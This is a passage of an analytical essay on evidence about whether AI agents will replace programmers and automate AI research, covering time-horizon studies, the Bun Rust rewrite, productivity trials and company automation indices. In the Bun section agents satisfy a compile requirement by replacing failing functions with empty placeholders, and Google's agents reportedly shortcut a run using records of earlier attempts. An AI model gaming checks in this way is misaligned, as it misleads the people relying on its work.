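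The shape of the curve is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

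The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new task set in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times, including failed human attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

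Measuring the newest models is harder still. METR had warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks, and the best models now have a reported horizon of about a working week. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks, but according to Newsroom America, METR had to estimate how long these would take people. A week-long horizon therefore has weaker support than an hour-long one, though measurement error is very unlikely to explain the whole increase.

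Automatic scoring also selects for well-specified work. Someone has to decide what counts as success before scoring a task this way, and that decision is most of a specification, even if the agent sees only part of it. For example, to write a reliable scoring program for "make the invoices easier to understand", someone must first decide what would make them easier. The same selection affects training. Developers have improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check answers and reward the model for correct ones.

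This helps explain why the 80% horizons Naam calculated for everyday work at OpenAI and Google were only minutes long. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is too short to establish a different trend, and everyday work may be harder for reasons other than vagueness. But his figures cover work people wanted done, so they are better evidence about the replacement claim than a longer horizon on tasks METR could score.

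### Bun and the operating system

Two projects from May 2026 show what agents can do at a much larger scale. One already had an exact description of the desired behaviour. In the other, Google said its agents had started from a single prompt.

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks. He wanted to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such faults. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at the usual prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased version of an Anthropic model, so he had an interest in the result. But Anthropic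 has since used the new version in one of its own products, where he says barely anyone noticed the change.

The agents could consult the old program on any question about what Bun should do, so they did not have to decide this themselves. Bun also already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. Before the agents started, Sumner spent three hours with the model working out how to translate each common pattern in the code, and the model wrote a guide from the results. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once, while others checked every change for faults.

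Even so, the agents sometimes followed an instruction in a way that defeated its purpose. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This is the same kind of mistake as satisfying "remove duplicate customers" with an empty list. Sumner noticed the placeholders and changed the reviewing agents' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

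Users and developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed. The team has fixed all of them. In one case, an agent had filled in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Large projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The old program contained the right number, but no test had checked it.

Google's agents had no old program to copy. Google (2026) announced that 93 agents had built an operating system, the basic software that controls a computer, "from a single prompt" for $916.92. The system could run the video game *Doom*, but Google says it lacked many features of a modern operating system and its code was below the standard of experienced developers. Google also says an earlier run finished suspiciously quickly because the agents had found records of previous attempts.

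In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call Google's single-prompt claim misleading because Google discloses later in the same post that the prompts ran to "many thousands of lines". That phrase appears in a description of how Google organised the agents into roles such as planner, programmer and auditor, so the long text may have been general instructions for teamwork, accompanied by a short request for the operating system. Google has not released the prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell.

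Rabanser and colleagues also make criticisms that do not depend on that passage. Google did not define what counted as human help, say how many attempts it took, or release the code and the agents' logs. It also did not check whether the agents had copied existing code. Simple operating systems are a common project for computer science students, and many are public. A model trained on them would have learned what such a system contains, so a brief request would be enough to specify one. Rabanser and colleagues still accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task with little or no supervision.

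| | Bun | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| What fixed the desired behaviour | The old program | A prompt that Google has not published, and a standard type of student project |
| How the agents could check their work | More than a million checks in existing tests | Whether the system ran *Doom*, and tests that the agents wrote |
| Human involvement | Three hours of preparation, then close supervision for 11 days | None in the final run, according to Google |
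| Reported cost | About $165,000 | $916.92 |
| Use of the result | In products | A demonstration |

The new version of Bun is better evidence than the operating system, even though the operating system's agents started with less and worked alone. People use the new Bun every day, while outsiders can test very little of the claim about the operating system. Bun supports the narrower conclusion that agents can produce half a million lines of dependable code when an existing program and thorough tests determine the right answer. Any company that wants to move an old system to a new language, and has tests as good as Bun's, could hope for a similar result.

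The sales manager has no earlier program that removes duplicates correctly and no tests that would detect a missing invoice. The Upwork experiment is a better guide to requests like this. In it, agents completed between 39% and 67% of jobs when they could question a client who knew all the answers. This result strongly supports the task claim. It is also evidence against the idea that language models only hide the old obstacle, because the client described the work in ordinary English and never wrote an exact specification.

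Some of the obstacle remains, because somebody still has to notice an omission that the agent didn't ask about, or recognise that a program is wrong even though it passes its tests. At present that person usually needs a programmer's skills. In the earlier calculation, a 50% chance that language models had removed the obstacle gave about a 23% chance of replacement. Each ten points added to the first figure adds a little over four to the second. The experiments justify some increase, and going from 50% to 60% would give 28%. A much larger increase would require evidence that agents reliably notice missing requirements without being told to look for them, but the best model in *PersonaCUABench* asked a question in fewer than a quarter of the cases where users had left the most out.

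## What happened to software output once AI wrote much of the code

Benchmarks and freelance jobs show what an agent can do with one task, but the replacement claim is about how many people an organisation needs. More direct evidence on that has been available since 2025, because AI now writes much of the code at some companies.

### Amodei's forecast and the share of code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to write much of the code sooner than it did. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". The transcript in The Singju Post (2025) is dated 11 March 2025, so the first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

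He did not say whose code he meant, but the dates were too early for the industry as a whole. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools. Even there, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored reached about 90% only by April 2026, and it rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found traceable use of AI in 17% of their pull requests by the end of the period. This figure undercounts AI use, which often leaves no trace.

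Amodei gave dates only for the task claim. He said that programmers would still have to specify the application, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to take over those jobs too, but only "eventually". His missed deadlines therefore count against his timing but provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace programmers.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. If a team writes 1,000 lines a week and an agent adds 9,000, the share is 90%, though the team writes as much as before. The extra lines might be a valuable product, tests that nobody would otherwise have written, or a long-winded version of something that needed only 500 lines. The share also doesn't show who decided what to build or who checked it.

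### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that measured how long work takes, which is closer to what matters. The trial, run for METR, involved 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bug fixes and features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers had defined the 246 tasks before the draw, producing more code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look more useful.

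The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts forecast larger cuts, 38% among machine-learning specialists and 39% among economists. But the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

That error is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains. The slowdown was not a general result, because these developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI tool, before the trial. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, and warned that the result did not imply AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail in the same setting.

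Results were better with later models, though how much better is unclear. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

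METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because AI had become useful enough to distort the experiment. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem. Some participants also ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

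The 19% slowdown applies to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the first half of 2025, not to the agents that programmers use now. The second trial does not provide a trustworthy figure to replace it.

### From lines of code to releases

Time per task, even when measured accurately, does not measure how much more software people get. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from writing code to releasing it. A developer saves related changes as a commit, submits them in a pull request, and eventually packages the project as a release that others can install.

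The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active one year earlier. They separated autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, from agents that work alongside the developer and from autonomous agents that complete an assigned task on their own. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Autonomous agents | Sum |
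|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Summaries of the paper use different figures from this table. Quartz (2026) compares 741% more lines of code with 20% more releases, both for agents working alongside a developer. MIT Sloan compares 180% more coding activity with 30% more releases, but the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, while the 30% excludes any contribution they made to releases. Without the autonomous agents, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%.

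The effect on releases is the least certain number in the table. It is based on the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. The effect was 29% for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of comparable tools from GitHub and OpenAI. Developers may also have put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. And people tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that their commits stayed 23% higher. That increase is too small to explain the rise in commits after AI adoption, but it is as large as the rise in releases.

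Brooks's formula can be used to estimate coding's share of the work from these figures. If coding became 2.45 times faster, as the commits suggest, and total output rose 1.3 times, coding must have been about 39% of the work. If coding became 10.7 times faster, as lines of code suggest, its share was 26%. Instant coding would multiply releases by at most 1.65 if the share was 39%, and by at most 1.35 if it was 26%. Both shares are above the one-sixth in Brooks's guideline but within the range from surveys of developers' time. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of the working day, depending on the study.

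The formula applies only loosely here. It assumes that each release needs a fixed amount of code, but the number of commits per release nearly doubled. Some of the additional code may be padding or may never have shipped.

Demirer and colleagues fit a model of their own, in which each step combines the output of the step before with human effort. If that earlier output is multiplied by *A* and people put in the same effort as before, the next step's output is multiplied by

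(0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that this would increase the number of files changed by 54%, and the measured increase was 51%. Even if lines of code grew without limit, the formula predicts only 59% more files changed.

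The researchers chose the model's constants to fit autocomplete, so its agreement there is expected. For agents working alongside developers, however, the model underpredicts the effect on files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds, presumably because agents also do some of the work at those steps. The limit calculated from autocomplete therefore did not hold for these agents.

If developers kept writing as much as before and agents produced all the additional lines, a 741% increase in lines would mean AI wrote 88% of the code, close to Amodei's 90%. In this data, that increase came with 20% more releases.

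Developers are releasing more apps, but people are not using the new ones more. Developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new apps in Google's app store recovered slightly after years of decline. In all three stores, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

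This counts against O'Reilly's argument that cheaper software will create enough demand to keep programmers employed. But apps compete for limited attention, and three months is a short time to attract users. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where unmet demand is probably larger.

### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues had access to such private data. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

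The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, but not all of the increase was due to AI. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more.

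The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and busy people use it more. Two stricter methods give average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time. They also consider their own result closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, since the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

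The engineers seem to have gamed the target less than one might expect. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show that customers got twice as much from the product.

The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial also took place in large, long-established projects. Much important software is old, so estimates from new projects are probably too high for a typical bank or hospital.

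Total pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while output per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were writing them by the end. Some of the newcomers may have been managers, who made the largest gains and had shipped little code before. This is one company, but if AI were replacing developers, one would expect fewer people to be contributing code.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

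Narayanan and Kapoor offer a general explanation for results like these. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing that decision, and delivering a tested product that somebody will answer for. Agents have greatly reduced the work of execution. Deciding and delivering still require people who understand the code, the business and its customers, so they expect even instant and perfect execution to change little from now on. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who lifts nothing by hand but has to keep the machine under control.

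Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is Brooks's with accountability added, and they support it with evidence on jobs. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap blamed AI for about 1,000 layoffs in April, after an activist investor had demanded cuts. New York State asks companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Companies may have reasons not to report automation to the state, but they also have reasons to credit AI in public, where it sounds better than a shortage of money. In a survey they cite of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because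 of AI already in use.

Layoffs are a poor test of whether companies need fewer programmers, because a company can hire fewer instead. Narayanan and Kapoor report a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment in coding jobs was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that compounds to a workforce roughly 9% smaller than it would have been. The study leaves out the self-employed, so part of the gap may be programmers who now work for themselves.

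Slower hiring hurts young people first. Layoff notices don't include people who never get a first job, and total employment can keep rising while beginners find it much harder to get in. The cause of slower hiring is disputable for the same reasons as the cause of layoffs. A company like Block, which had hired too many people in the pandemic, would probably have taken on fewer beginners with or without AI, and a company that cuts posts because it expects AI to improve has reduced hiring before AI can do the work. Evidence on whether AI makes beginners less useful is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Demirer and colleagues' study, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. But if judgment is now the scarce skill, employers have a reason to prefer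 people who already have it.

The longer record is more favourable to the profession. The economist DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, counts 500,000 computer programmers in the United States in 1995, and 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers in 2025. His totals differ from the labour bureau's, but they show the same shift from the narrower job of programmer to the broader one of developer. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. That is a base rate of less than half a percent, but it covers only occupations that disappeared completely, so a profession that lost half its members would still count as having survived.

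Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the history of programming languages. Fortran, Cobol and SQL each arrived with hopes that people without special training would write their own software, but, they write, "It never happened." This is too strong, since Cobol and later spreadsheets both brought in many people who were not professional programmers. They argue that the hard part was always the judgment needed to make good decisions and take responsibility for them, not the syntax. If so, the earlier hopes all failed for the same reason, and their failure counts against language models only to the extent that agents also lack that judgment.

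### Whether agents will also decide and check

However, agents may take over the other two parts as well. Autocomplete only helped people write code, but autonomous agents now open pull requests. Demirer and colleagues say the gap between code written and software shipped may narrow as tools handle more of the steps between the two.

Code review has already begun to shift from people to automated tools. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed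 without explicit review.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this need not continue, because laws and professional norms can keep people responsible for what they ship. They also say that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release important code without understanding it. But unreliability is a limit on capability that may not last. If AI becomes reliable enough, their prediction that better models will make little difference depends on companies continuing to pay for human checks they no longer strictly need. The company in He and colleagues' study had reasons to be careful, since other businesses used its software to support their customers, but automated review still overtook human review there within months.

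It is less clear that the checking was as good. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, nor did the rate of follow-up fixes after AI-authored changes. These coarse measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dataset of developers' sessions with agents in which commits made with little supervision introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the human rate, though the developers volunteered and may not be typical.

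AI has taken over less of the work of deciding what to build. The engineers at that company still made those choices, and agents still seldom ask about requirements that the user left out. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to do the same, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. This describes the past accurately, but it doesn't show how many people companies will need to make the harder decisions. A company might need three people to make them where it once needed thirty to write the code.

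The productivity gains measured so far would support only a mild version of the claim that AI will replace developers. If demand for software stayed the same, a 1.46-fold gain would let a company do the same work with 32% fewer developers, and a 1.3-fold gain with 23% fewer. Demand would only have to grow by 46% or 30%, respectively, to cancel those losses. Larger gains would need larger growth in demand, and the app stores give little reason to assume that users will always want more software.

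The other limitation is that most of this data ends by the spring of 2026, about a year after agents came into wide use, and agents have improved since. Growing employment in that first year refutes any forecast that programmers would be gone by now, but it is much weaker evidence about the next fifteen years. Suppose such growth had a 90% chance if AI will never replace most programmers, and a 70% chance if it will within fifteen years. A forecaster who put the chance of replacement at 28% after the experiments on vague instructions should then lower it to about 23%.

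## Whether the argument carries over to AI research

The sales manager who wants to remove duplicate customers can at least recognise most wrong results, but researchers often can't. In 2026, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto was working with colleagues on AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become unreliable when new data stops resembling the old, and the team wanted a method to detect the change.

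Nobody could have written the researchers a specification. They had to decide which kinds of change matter, which signals inside a model might reveal such a change, and what data would make a fair test. If the first six signals reveal nothing, they also have to decide whether to try a seventh or abandon the idea. A client can't settle these questions by stating a preference, because the right choices depend on facts that nobody knows yet.

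Much AI research resembles ordinary programming. The goal may be to make a training program run faster or a model score higher on a benchmark, and a machine can measure every attempt. The claim that AI will automate AI research covers both this work and research that is less like programming, and the evidence for the two is very different. The history also differs from that of automatic programming, because hardly anyone has predicted that AI research will be automated by a specific date.

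### I. J. Good's forecast and the older tools

The main exception is I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Situational Awareness quotes this argument in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

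Nobody built the machine Good predicted, but that is little evidence against such forecasts. "More probable than not" could mean 60%, and well-calibrated 60% forecasts still fail four times in ten. Good gave more than one date, but his estimates share a cause, so they count as about one failed trial. Under Davidson's formula, one failed trial lowers a starting chance of 5% to 4.8%.

His failed prediction also concerns only the first half of his argument, that the machine would be built. No one has been able to test whether an explosion would follow, because the machine doesn't exist. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject the inference. They distinguish AI that can improve AI as well as human researchers do, at equal cost, from progress that keeps accelerating without more people or computing power. The first need not lead to the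 second if new ideas become harder to find or if experiments have to wait for chips.

The record of software tools that automate parts of AI research goes back further. Compilers spared AI researchers from writing numeric codes, and software libraries later spared them from rewriting the same mathematics for every model. Better tools helped produce better AI systems, some of which then became tools themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI has long had such feedback loops. None produced runaway progress, and companies kept needing more researchers. At a 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts accordingly saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

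The history of automatic programming is good evidence against expecting runaway progress just because AI now helps to build AI. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI will take over AI research, because compilers could not propose experiments, and because AI could take over all of that research and still make progress at an ordinary pace.

### Research tasks with a fixed score

Agents have improved fastest on tasks where someone has fixed the goal and the test in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such task, which the company gives to each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview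 made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not measure the speed-up in real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative. By Brooks's arithmetic, even a true 52-fold gain in a stage that takes half the training time would not quite double the overall speed. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while agents improve the parts that are easy to measure, then slows when the other parts take up most of the time. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast.

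A second experiment by Anthropic gave the agents more freedom. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0% if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If those two levels are 60% and 80% of questions right, a strong model that gets 70% right scores 50%. Two human researchers scored about 23% after about a week. A team of agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

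The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did more than write code that people had specified. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The choice of score matters because the agents' method scored extremely well but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so it was not quite what the company needed.

### Two questions without an answer key

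Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions that had no score. One was Nguyen's, and the other, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. Both teams had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, but had not yet published them, so an agent could not look up their findings. The teams stated their questions without hinting at promising approaches. One or more of the original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

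The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and specialised processors for its experiments. They did the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

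The papers scored poorly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas received a 2 and the one on changing data received a 1. The agent that wrote the second paper had tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal inside the model would help. Nguyen called this a "huge leap". Like the request about duplicates, the agent's question was open, and the agent settled on an answer that was easy to reach but of little use.

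Kirgis and colleagues had given the agent an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper, and it correctly objected that six failed statistics did not establish a general result. The agents responded to reviews like this by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have gone back and tried something else. They had also given up their more ambitious ideas early. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

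The reviewer supplied with the agents never accepted a draft, and both final papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. If they can, developers could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research, much as they now use automatic tests to train them to write better code. That could encourage people who expect rapid progress.

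Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Still, scores of 1 and 2 from confident reviewers are not borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failings.

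AI-written papers have passed peer review elsewhere. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such cases because papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

The result may not hold for the stronger models released since then. But METR's staff later found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, so the weakness probably remains.

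### How much of AI research is open-ended

Anthropic replies that this kind of judgment may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at much of that work. If people choose the directions and agents do everything else, each person can direct far more work than before.

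Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If nearly all of it is raising well-defined scores, the two rejected papers are weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. But some of the work requires judgement, as when somebody at Anthropic noticed that the method for supervising stronger models did not transfer and decided whether that mattered. An organisation that runs ten times as many experiments has ten times as many results to judge. Anthropic reports that human code review is already a bottleneck there, and that its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

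Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

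It is easy to improve on a human choice that turned out badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A research assistant that often spots bad decisions but usually can't improve on good ones is useful, but not yet ready to be in charge. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more important, and is the best public sign that the models' judgment is improving along with their other abilities. However, this evidence comes from one company, which used its own model as the judge.

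### The companies' own measures

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher next, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision. So the intern fulfils something like the task claim, applied to research. The research claim, which includes choosing and judging the work, is about the planned automated researcher, which does not exist yet.

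Even the intern often needs help. Over the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded those that were uncertain. This probably removed much of the open-ended work, where success is hard to judge.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its priorities and judge its results is better evidence.

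Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's figures as a sign that agents are improving much more slowly at real research work than on benchmarks. He calculates that the length of research task on which agents reach 80% success grew little between June and October 2026. However, OpenAI reports that their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Both can be true if most of the gain came before June, or if it came mainly on longer tasks where success is still far below 80%. Neither figure is based on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which can keep the success rate flat while the agents get better.

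Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" a task at level 4, meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 4 accounted for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above level 3, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction.

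The word "leads" suggests more than this definition requires, since a person still chooses the task and writes the prompt. Only at level 5 would the system find the problem itself, decide how to address it, and test and deploy a solution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no area of its work at that level. The company built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, which outsiders cannot inspect. That may change, because Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

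### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

None of these measures shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. Some analysts expect the effect to be enormous. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the hypothesis that systems able to handle the whole cycle of AI development would build better systems, which would then build even better ones, in a runaway loop.

Cunningham and colleagues work out what such a loop would need. They express it as a product of three quantities, and progress accelerates on its own only if the product is greater than 1:

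(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

They estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

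One estimate of the actual gain per point uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own output at about 4 times what it would be without AI. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the same models would have made researchers roughly ten times as productive.

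The 9% figure is probably too high. Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Besides staff time, research also needs computing power for experiments, and agents cannot supply that by working faster.

But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. A productivity gain of 9% per point would then be enough, but 4% would not. So the loop probably did not sustain itself in this period, but the margin is narrow. The researchers also think that the productivity gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration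 in the near future.

### How much of the discount transfers

Past failures of coding forecasts give almost no reason to discount predictions that AI will automate research judged by a fixed score. Agents already do this work, and the closest precedents are forecasts that specific programming tasks would be automated, which have a fairly good record.

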